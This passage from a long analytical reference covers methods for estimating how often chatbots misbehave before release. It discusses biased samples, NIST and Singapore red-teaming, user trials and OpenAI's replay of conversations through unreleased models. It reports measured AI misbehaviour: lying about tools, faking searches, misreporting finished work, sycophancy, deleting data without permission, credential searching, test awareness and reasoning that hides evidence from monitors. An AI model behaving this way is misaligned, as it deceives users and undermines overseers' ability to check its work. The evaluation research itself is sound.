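A biased sample can still be useful for tracking change. The COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey, though very large, systematically overestimated vaccination rates in the US. *Big data, big problems* (2021) acknowledges this but explains that the survey was meant to quickly detect local trends, such as a sudden rise in symptoms. If a pilot keeps the same testers, a developer can use their reports to judge whether a new snapshot is worse than the last one, at least for the work those testers do.

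### Weighting testers to match the public

Post-stratification corrects for a sample's makeup. The developer divides its testers or their conversations into groups, finds the rate of a problem in each, and averages those rates, weighting each group by its share of public use instead of its share of the pilot.

Suppose a model is sycophantic in 1% of work conversations and 9% of others. If 95% of a pilot's conversations are about work, the overall rate is 1.4%. In the 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT, 27% of use was for work. With that share, the overall rate would be 6.8%.

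Reweighting has worked with a very unrepresentative sample. Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data* describes a daily opt-in poll that researchers ran on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. They asked people whether they supported Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, and for basic demographic details. One analysis split the electorate into 6,528 groups, estimated support in each with a statistical model, and weighted the groups by their share of voters. The adjusted results were close to those of standard telephone polls, and the researchers' forecasts agreed with those of leading analysts, who had combined hundreds of traditional polls.

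The researchers took the groups' shares from 2008 election exit polls, and the results hardly changed when they used the 2012 exit polls instead. A developer with a popular chatbot can get similar figures by classifying its existing traffic, though these figures will be less reliable for a new kind of product.

The adjustment also relies on gamers voting much like non-gamers of the same age, sex and so on. *Non-probability samples*, from the textbook Bit by Bit, gives an example where that kind of assumption fails. People who volunteer are more likely to agree to take surveys, so a survey will overestimate volunteering even after weighting. Similarly, a developer could weight its opt-in testers to match the public's age, sex and occupation and still have a sample of people who enjoy trying new software.

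Even careful pollsters have this problem. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a 2024 US election survey that chose its sample to match the population. In the states with the most respondents, such as California and Texas, the survey's error for Trump's vote was more than ten standard deviations. In states with few respondents, such as Vermont and Wyoming, it was within the expected range. Bigger samples have a much smaller expected error, so a similar bias amounted to more standard deviations in the large states, even if the estimates there were no further from the truth.

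### Groups with few or no conversations

Weighting also fails when a group is nearly empty. The invented pilot from the start of this reference had 20,000 conversations, of which four were of a type that makes up 2% of public use. Post-stratification gives each of the four a weight of 100, since the type is a hundred times as common in public use. If none of them went wrong, the estimated failure rate for the type is zero, whatever the weight. If one had gone wrong, the estimated failure rate across all public use would have jumped to 0.5%.

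With no failures in four conversations, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 53%. (The rule of three gives 75%, but it is too rough for such a small sample.) The table shows how the limit falls as the pilot adds conversations of this type without a failure.

| Conversations of this type | Upper limit within the type | Most it could add to the public failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% |
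| 4 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.19% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.015% |

The standard check on weighted data would not reveal this problem. Statisticians usually calculate an effective sample size from the weights alone, dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. For this pilot the result is about 6,800, which seems ample even though only four conversations represent 2% of public use. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns that this measure also ignores any selection bias that remains after weighting.

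Weighting can't correct for a group with no testers, because there are no results to multiply. A statistical model like the one used for the Xbox poll can estimate the missing results from similar groups. This is reasonable for women in their forties in a small state, but it would be reckless to estimate how an AI model handles conversations about suicide from how it handles spreadsheets.

The developer would need two million conversations from its current partners to get 400 of the missing type, or it could recruit people to have those 400. It should then give the small sample far more weight than its share of the data. Meng recommends this weighting whenever researchers combine a small, high-quality sample with a large, poor one.

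### Field tests with ordinary users

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has piloted field tests in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. The program's designers included Reva Schwartz and Rumman Chowdhury, who argued for field tests in *Reality Check*. NIST wants the tests to show what people encounter when they use a system, whom it helps or harms, and how often.

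In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organizations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot. Testers used chatbots to learn about a TV series without spoilers, plan a meal around their own dietary needs, or plan a trip. These mild tasks stood in for serious risks. A chatbot that reveals the end of a series might also reveal private information, and one that invents a landmark might invent other facts.

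Field testers began with a conversation on any topic they liked. They then spent as long as they needed on each task and answered questions about it, including whether they would cook the meal or take the trip. NIST also ran scripted prompts and had red teamers try to make the applications fail. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the riskiest. Scores can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

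| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner looked much safer with the scripted prompts than in the field test, and the meal planner looked much riskier. The content of the scripts may explain this. The travel script was about a single weekend trip to Baltimore, while field testers chose their own destinations. The meal script repeatedly included requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs under new restrictions, and one prompt wanted them "the more raw, the better", which is a harsher test than most people's meal requests.

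The field testers' ratings were also unreliable. Compared with the annotators who read the conversations, the testers rated the travel and meal planners as less risky and the TV guide as riskier. This is only suggestive, because the two groups answered different questions, but it is another reason to read the conversations.

Reading the conversations takes work. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. In one early set of judgments about whether an application had broken its rules, they could not decide in 111 of 741 cases (15%). Deciding whether a chatbot has been too flattering would probably be harder than deciding whether it has given away a story's ending.

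*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in ARIA's red teaming, which was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. The organizers specifically invited people with relevant expertise, such as AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers and policymakers. They later picked red teamers from the 30 highest scorers to test office software at a security conference. Open enrollment stops a developer from choosing its testers, but the group still includes only people who decide to sign up, and selecting the best scorers makes it even less typical of the public.

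### Month-long studies with the public

Two randomized trials have followed larger groups for a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Fang, Liu and colleagues ran the other, the OpenAI and MIT study that found worse outcomes among heavier users (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025).

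| | UK trial | OpenAI and MIT trial |
|---|---|---|
| People who started | 2,028 adults, representative of the UK census | 2,539 US adults from an online research panel |
| Share who finished | 89% | 39% |
| Model | Llama 3.1, in five versions from cold to very friendly | GPT-4o, by text or in one of two styles of voice |
| Task | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, on personal topics or UK policy | At least 5 minutes every day, on personal, impersonal or free topics |

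Neither team tested a model that was awaiting release, but a developer could use the same methods before a launch.

Kirk and colleagues found that short tests of what users like, such as a brief A/B test, can show a model's initial appeal but miss most of its later effects. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions, which behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user, 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. The friendlier versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

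The model's friendliness also affected its honesty. In separate tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though the participants used only settings between these two.

A representative sample can include many of the people a partner pilot lacks. In the UK trial, 4% of participants already used AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. That is about 80 people, enough to study as a group.

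Random assignment also leads people to have conversations they might not have chosen, which narrows the exposure gap but makes the conversations less natural. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared support from an AI with support from a person, and its title gives the main result. People who are told to confide in a chatbot may therefore react differently from people who seek one out.

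Fang and colleagues found that among people who spent more time with the chatbot, impersonal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones. The effect was small and the trial had no group without a chatbot, but the result suggests that developers should look for dependence in impersonal chats as well as personal ones.

Their trial also shows how paid participants can differ from the users they are meant to represent. Participants were asked to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and averaged 5.3. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Also, 61% of those who enrolled did not finish, which could bias the results if people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave.

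People who completed the OpenAI and MIT study received $100 each, about $98,000 in all. At that rate, a developer could pay 2,000 people for $200,000, although staff to monitor and read the conversations would cost extra. A large AI company may care more about the month's delay than the money.

### Regional red teaming in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has recruited testers in Burmese and Thai through partner institutes across Asia. Matching a sample to one country's census would not supply these testers. In IMDA's first challenge, in late 2024, 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models for cultural bias, and another 308 people took part online.

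According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the challenge's organizers told participants to write as ordinary users, not attackers. One person asked which ethnic neighborhoods of Singapore were likely to have the most crime, and a model replied that immigrant areas tend to have higher crime rates. In half a day, participating experts found 1,335 responses that annotators accepted as biased. Of these, 69.4% were in regional languages and the rest were in English.

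These figures show that such failures were easy to find, but not how common they are in normal use. IMDA acknowledges that the participants' language skills affected the split, that they gave the models different prompts, and that some prompts were leading. It also reports that 86.1% of the failures took only one prompt. But participants earned more points for using fewer prompts and were urged to stop at three, so the contest can't show what happens in a long conversation.

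Judging the answers was the hardest part. Annotators rejected about 40% of the responses that participants had flagged, in person and online, and some found it hard to label borderline cases as simply harmful or not. IMDA had to find people who knew each language and culture well, train them and check their work. A developer that recruits testers in several languages will also need reviewers for each language.

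A second challenge, in January 2026, allowed a better comparison between languages. More than 80 invited experts from 14 countries tried to make simulated applications leak secrets, working through the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorted the attacks into four kinds and calculated how often each succeeded. Three kinds worked more often in regional languages, by 1 to 31 percentage points, and the fourth worked more often in English.

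The applications ran on two fairly small models, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models. But the results show that a developer can't apply a single correction to its English results, because the difference between languages depended on the kind of attack.

### Vulnerable people in a trial

Any large trial with ordinary people will include some who are vulnerable, even if the organizers don't intend it. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about three people in a trial of 2,000 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. That is too few to measure how well a model responds to them, but the organizers still need a plan for helping them.

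Both month-long trials had ethics approval, informed consent and monitoring. Fang and colleagues gave participants details of mental health support in the consent form and after every survey, and watched for extreme use. The personal topics in their trial were gentle, such as what participants were most grateful for. Kirk and colleagues note that they studied the general population, and that reports of mental health crises suggest more vulnerable users can come to real harm.

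The best argument for including such people is that they will use the model after release anyway, in far larger numbers, without having agreed to an experiment and perhaps without anyone monitoring them. If developers exclude them from every trial, they will first use the model under those conditions.

That argument doesn't extend to people in a crisis, who may be unable to give meaningful consent. It is stronger for people with a past or stable condition, who can weigh the risks and may want products that work for them. A cautious developer could begin with clinicians, move on to consenting adults from the general public, and then invite people with a stable condition, with a clinician on call and clear rules for stopping. Both trials were limited to adults, and children would need separate safeguards, including a parent's consent.

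These protections make a trial less like ordinary use. A monitor should step in when a conversation becomes disturbing, but the researchers then won't see how it would have ended. A trial with few bad outcomes is therefore partly evidence that the safeguards worked, and a developer can't assume the same results for a product without them.

### Simulated users

Language models that play the part of users avoid the ethical problem and cost very little. They can also write in many languages and continue for hundreds of messages. A developer could create a million of them in a weekend, but Meng's point about volunteers also applies to them. If simulated users describe their problems more clearly than real people do, results from a million of them will be as biased as results from a thousand, despite a much smaller margin of error.

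The evidence so far does not support replacing real users with simulated ones. In the Oxford medical trial, simulated patients got better results than real participants, and their results were a poor predictor of the real ones. ARIA's scripted prompts are a simpler substitute, since they can't react to what a chatbot says, but they were also misleading about how the applications performed with people.

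Simulation is more reliable when the question is only how a model responds to a particular message. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues needed to know whether participants could talk the chatbot out of its assigned personality, for example by asking it to act more like a close friend. They could test this with simulated requests because the answer didn't depend on human feelings. Their method of controlling the model held up much better than written instructions did.

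The researchers did need real people to find out that the friendlier chatbots lost much of their appeal over 20 sessions while users grew more attached to them. A simulated user could predict this only if its interest faded and its attachment grew at the same rates as a real person's, and a developer would need data from real people to check that.

A developer could test simulated users on a model it has already released by giving them and recruited people the same tasks and checking whether the same failures appear at similar rates. Good agreement would justify using the simulated users for similar tasks on the next model, with a smaller group of real people as a check. The developer would have to repeat the comparison for each kind of use, because a simulation that is accurate for travel planning may be very inaccurate for conversations about grief.

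## Replaying public conversations through an unreleased model

A developer can reuse real users' messages instead of inventing users. Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues propose, replays past ChatGPT conversations through an unreleased model. Because the situations come from the public's own messages, the test can cover topics such as divorce or headaches even if a pilot's partners never ask about them.

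### The five steps

1. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the developer's list.
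4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the instructions for a grader (a model that judges each reply), and counts the cases. If 30 of 100,000 replies show a problem, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same grader judges real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

Suppose someone told GPT-5.2 that their coworkers were secretly filming them, and got a careful reply. The simulation discards that reply and has GPT-5.4 answer the same message, without showing the user the new answer. If GPT-5.4 confirms the suspicion, the grader counts the answer as a case of reinforcing paranoia.

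Replaying public conversations narrows both of a pilot's gaps. Conversations that contain the trigger are about as common in the sample as in the public traffic it came from, and a case counts if the grader recognizes it, even if the user would have enjoyed the reply.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast each of the last three releases from conversations with the model before it. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about tools. General sycophancy was not on the list, although one category covered replies that reinforce delusions.

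The table gives six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
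| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation's forecast came within 5% of the actual rate. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, while an estimate based on GPT-5.2's rate would have been about three times too low.

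The error in the forecast for emotional reliance is more worrying for anyone who hopes replay can make up for a pilot's lack of vulnerable users. The predicted rate was slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate rose to two and a half times GPT-5.2's.

Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI reports that the median forecast across all three releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

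A developer may care more about whether a problem will become more or less common than about its exact rate. For nine kinds of disallowed content, OpenAI already had a test that could predict this, made of difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three releases, these nine categories gave 27 cases, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

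Three of the six wrong predictions from the prompts concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the prompts on that topic, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremist content, nine out of ten predictions from the simulation were correct, compared with seven from the prompts.

In the other 14 cases, where rates changed less, the simulation got the direction right eight times and the prompts nine, both not much better than a coin toss. Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot, only how large a change the simulation predicts. By the paper's rounded figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of those, which is a good record over a small number of cases.

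### Compared with assuming that nothing changes

The simplest baseline is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate overall. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those and in three of the other nine.

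Williams and colleagues had chosen the overall score in advance. If a forecast gives a behavior the probability p, and the behavior then appears in K of N replies, the score is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the actual result less surprising. The score is then averaged over the categories.

This average depends mostly on common behaviors. In units of one in 10,000, the simulation did worse than the no-change assumption by 10.0 on fabricated facts and 5.7 on calculator hacking, but better by 9.7 on lying about tools. On reinforcing delusions, it did worse by 0.02. The overall result therefore provides almost no information about rare problems that mainly affect vulnerable people, and this would be true even if the simulation had won.

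Predicting no change is also hard to improve on when little changes, as in many categories between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But a developer can't use that prediction to find out that a new model is worse.

The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, after the model's release. It first looked at the real results on April 21, so it could not have fitted either set to them. The first set did about as well as the second against the no-change assumption, beating it in 11 categories.

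### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This replay used the users' actual messages, so any remaining error came from the simulated environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies in those conversations with its replies in GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what people wrote.

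The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

The result applies to one ChatGPT model replacing another. The two sets of conversations were only a few months apart and came from much the same kind of user. Someone who asked GPT-5.2 for recipes in January was probably still asking GPT-5.4 for them in March. The small error therefore doesn't show that conversations from a trading firm would predict those from a household.

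A developer could measure that difference directly by replaying partners' conversations and the public's through the same model and using the same graders for both. The difference in how often each problem appears would show how much the choice of users affects its rate. OpenAI's ChatGPT sample excludes the enterprise and API traffic that this experiment would need.

Even among the same users, the rate of a given kind of misbehavior can change within a few weeks. The rate often varied more while one model was available than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also updating ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, so not all of the variation came from users. The team now thinks sampling only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

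### Finding problems that nobody has listed

The audit in the third step is meant to find unexpected behaviors. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. They call this limited evidence because it involved only one fairly common behavior that they already knew about.

An audit of about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new problems. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any problem that appeared at least ten times. A problem with a true rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average in a sample that size, and almost certainly at least ten times.

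The assumption about the audit is harder to check than the arithmetic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a useful test of a similar monitor, which looks for misbehavior in coding work by the company's staff. OpenAI took real cases of serious misbehavior and removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to make each case new to it. On a severity scale of 0 to 4, the monitor still rated 95% of the cases at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them the 3 they should have received. Human reviewers mostly looked at cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed many serious problems that the monitor rated 2.

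### WildChat as a substitute for current users

Williams and colleagues ran the closest published test of whether conversations from one population predict a model's behavior problems with another. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors resembled power users more than typical users. They then compared the rates of behavior problems in these replies with the rates in real ChatGPT use.

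The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. That is surprisingly good for a sample that was two or three years old and came from unusual users. But WildChat was much less useful for predicting which of two models would misbehave more. Those predictions were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The rates to be predicted ranged over four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. A developer can therefore use WildChat to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a problem has become twice as common.

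The method did worst on the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that the raw errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. But they also give an average error of 3.6 times across all the misalignment categories, including those six, so the two figures must be calculated differently. A few very large errors may account for the larger figure.

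The conversations were mostly short, which helps explain the weakness. About 67% had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A model has little opportunity to misreport hours of work in such short exchanges.

WildChat's advantage is that anyone can use it. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this means that behavior in ordinary chats predicts behavior in dangerous situations or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models.

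I think the WildChat results are good evidence that a sample of chats doesn't have to match the public closely to give a rough idea of the problems the public would have with a model. They are weak evidence about partners, because partners' work often involves tools, long documents and code, where WildChat's predictions were poorest.

### Whom and what replay leaves out

The traffic missing from OpenAI's ChatGPT sample may have very different rates of misbehavior. A companion app built on the API, for example, could have a far higher rate of emotional reliance than ChatGPT, and some people open a temporary chat before asking something private. Reweighting the sample can't add these missing conversations.

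The people in the sample were also talking to an older model, and the new model writes only the final reply in each conversation. If the new model tends to flatter people a little more with every exchange, the simulation will miss most of that increase.

Users may react to the new model in ways that old conversations don't show. A replay before the launch of GPT-5 might have shown that it was less likely than GPT-4o to endorse a delusion, but not that many people would feel they had lost a friend in GPT-4o.

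A developer also can't sample uses that don't exist yet, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work if a model's capabilities expanded suddenly.

### Anthropic's two tests of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic tried a related approach before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, in addition to collecting customer feedback. It took conversations from its website and app that users had rated or automated filters had flagged as possibly harmful, and identified seven common kinds of problem in them, including invented facts, inflated praise, and inaccurate reports of how much of a task the model had finished. It then compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 in two ways.

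| | Prevalence test | Resampling test |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Rated or flagged ones from an A/B test of the two models in late January 2026 | Rated or flagged ones in which Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 had shown a problem |
| What Anthropic measured | How often each problem occurred | How often the same problem returned when each Opus model rewrote the reply five times |
| Misreported task completion | Opus 4.6 worse | Opus 4.6 better |
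| Giving up ethical limits over a long conversation | Opus 4.6 better | No clear improvement |

Anthropic did not explain why the tests disagreed about misreported completion. Both results may be correct, because the resampling test covers only situations that had already caused trouble for older models, while the prevalence test also includes situations where only the new model fails.

As an invented example, suppose that 1% of conversations contain an old kind of trap and 10% contain some other long task. Opus 4.5 misreports its work in 40% of the traps and 1% of the other tasks, while Opus 4.6 does so in 20% of the traps and 6% of the other tasks. The resampling test would show that the misreporting rate had halved, but the prevalence test would show that misreporting had risen from 0.5% of conversations to 0.8%.

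The methods could also have produced the disagreement. If a model asked a question or used a tool earlier than the original model had, Anthropic often couldn't score the reply and left it out. If Opus 4.6 did this more often in difficult cases, it would look better than it was. Conversations chosen because Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 failed in them could also be unusually hard for Opus 4.5, which belongs to the same generation and may share more of their weaknesses.

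The prevalence test may also be biased, because it includes only rated or flagged conversations. If people rated Opus 4.6 more often when it claimed to have finished something, the problem would seem more common even if it wasn't. Anthropic also said it had not fully validated its automated judgments for some of the problems.

Neither test estimates how often the public encounters these problems, since rated and flagged conversations are not typical. But in the A/B test, people wrote to the new model and could react to its replies, which no replay allows. A developer that can run only one of the two would learn more about the public from the A/B test, provided it reads the conversations, as Anthropic did, and doesn't just count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

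### Later forecasts and coding agents

OpenAI used replay for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before the paper appeared, and acknowledged that its estimates probably had a meaningful bias. The fifth step then failed because, by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that summer, it had changed the simulation too much to compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with the real rates, according to the GPT-5.6 system card. This removed much of the method's appeal, which is that outsiders can see whether a forecast came true.

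The same card predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misreport finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, and hide uncertainty 10% less often. Replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5 still produced estimates that were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations cancels some of that error, but a forecast change of 10% deserves little confidence.

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chats because they act on files and networks. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools and write what each command would have returned. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, a judge that saw a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the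 imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past commands and read-only access to the network. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These simulations have had some success. The one for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use.

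OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly always in minor ways. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT 5.5* that this still seemed to count as backsliding. A developer can use a forecast to estimate roughly how often a model will overstep, but still has to judge how much of that is acceptable.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. However, Astra searched for credentials more often.

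Astra also showed signs of thinking it was being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Replay had almost completely avoided this problem in ordinary chats, where GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed chats and 5.4% of real ones as tests. The difference may be partly due to the imitated tools. In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, a reply to a reader's question listed tool errors and unexpectedly edited files as things that make a model suspect a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags.

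These tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, who are even less like the public than most partners. OpenAI says the results do not directly measure safety outside the company.

### Graders that rely on the model's reasoning

Replaying conversations can measure only the behavior that the grader detects, and the grader needs to read the model's reasoning to detect several kinds of deception. For example, OpenAI counts a "fabricated fact" when the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. If a model stops writing this in its reasoning, the measured rate will fall even if the model is no more honest.

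This became a practical concern with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's authors, said he was deeply worried by the trend. If the monitor were less than half as likely to catch serious misbehavior by Astra as by Sol, that could explain the whole difference between Astra's 34 flags and Sol's 73. A drop that large seems unlikely for the worst cases, because OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are often recognizable without the reasoning, but it is more plausible for subtle deception.

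Another OpenAI project looks for unknown problems through users' messages. OpenAI says it uses models to search past chats for places where the user's mood worsened, and then to check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. This could catch misbehavior that doesn't show up in the model's reasoning, but it is poorly suited to detecting flattery, which tends to improve people's mood.

### Privacy

OpenAI automatically removes account details and other identifying information before replaying the conversations of users who agreed to share their data, and it publishes only totals.

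Some users may still object. Agreeing to help improve a product does not obviously mean agreeing to have a conversation about suicide replayed through an experimental model. Removing a name also may not hide a person's identity if they have described their job, their town and their divorce. But the replay sends nothing back to the user, and without it the developer might discover a dangerous reply only after a person in distress had received it.

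Protecting privacy can also make the forecasts worse. OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details had made GPT-5.5 seem to fabricate facts more often than it did. And because the conversations are private, outside researchers can't repeat the main experiment. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to help by checking public collections of conversations, made with users' consent, against their own private data. They especially want newer collections that include long conversations and tool use.

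OpenAI would probably also need business partners' permission to replay their conversations and compare them with the public's, because its published business terms bar it from using customers' conversations to improve its products unless they agree.
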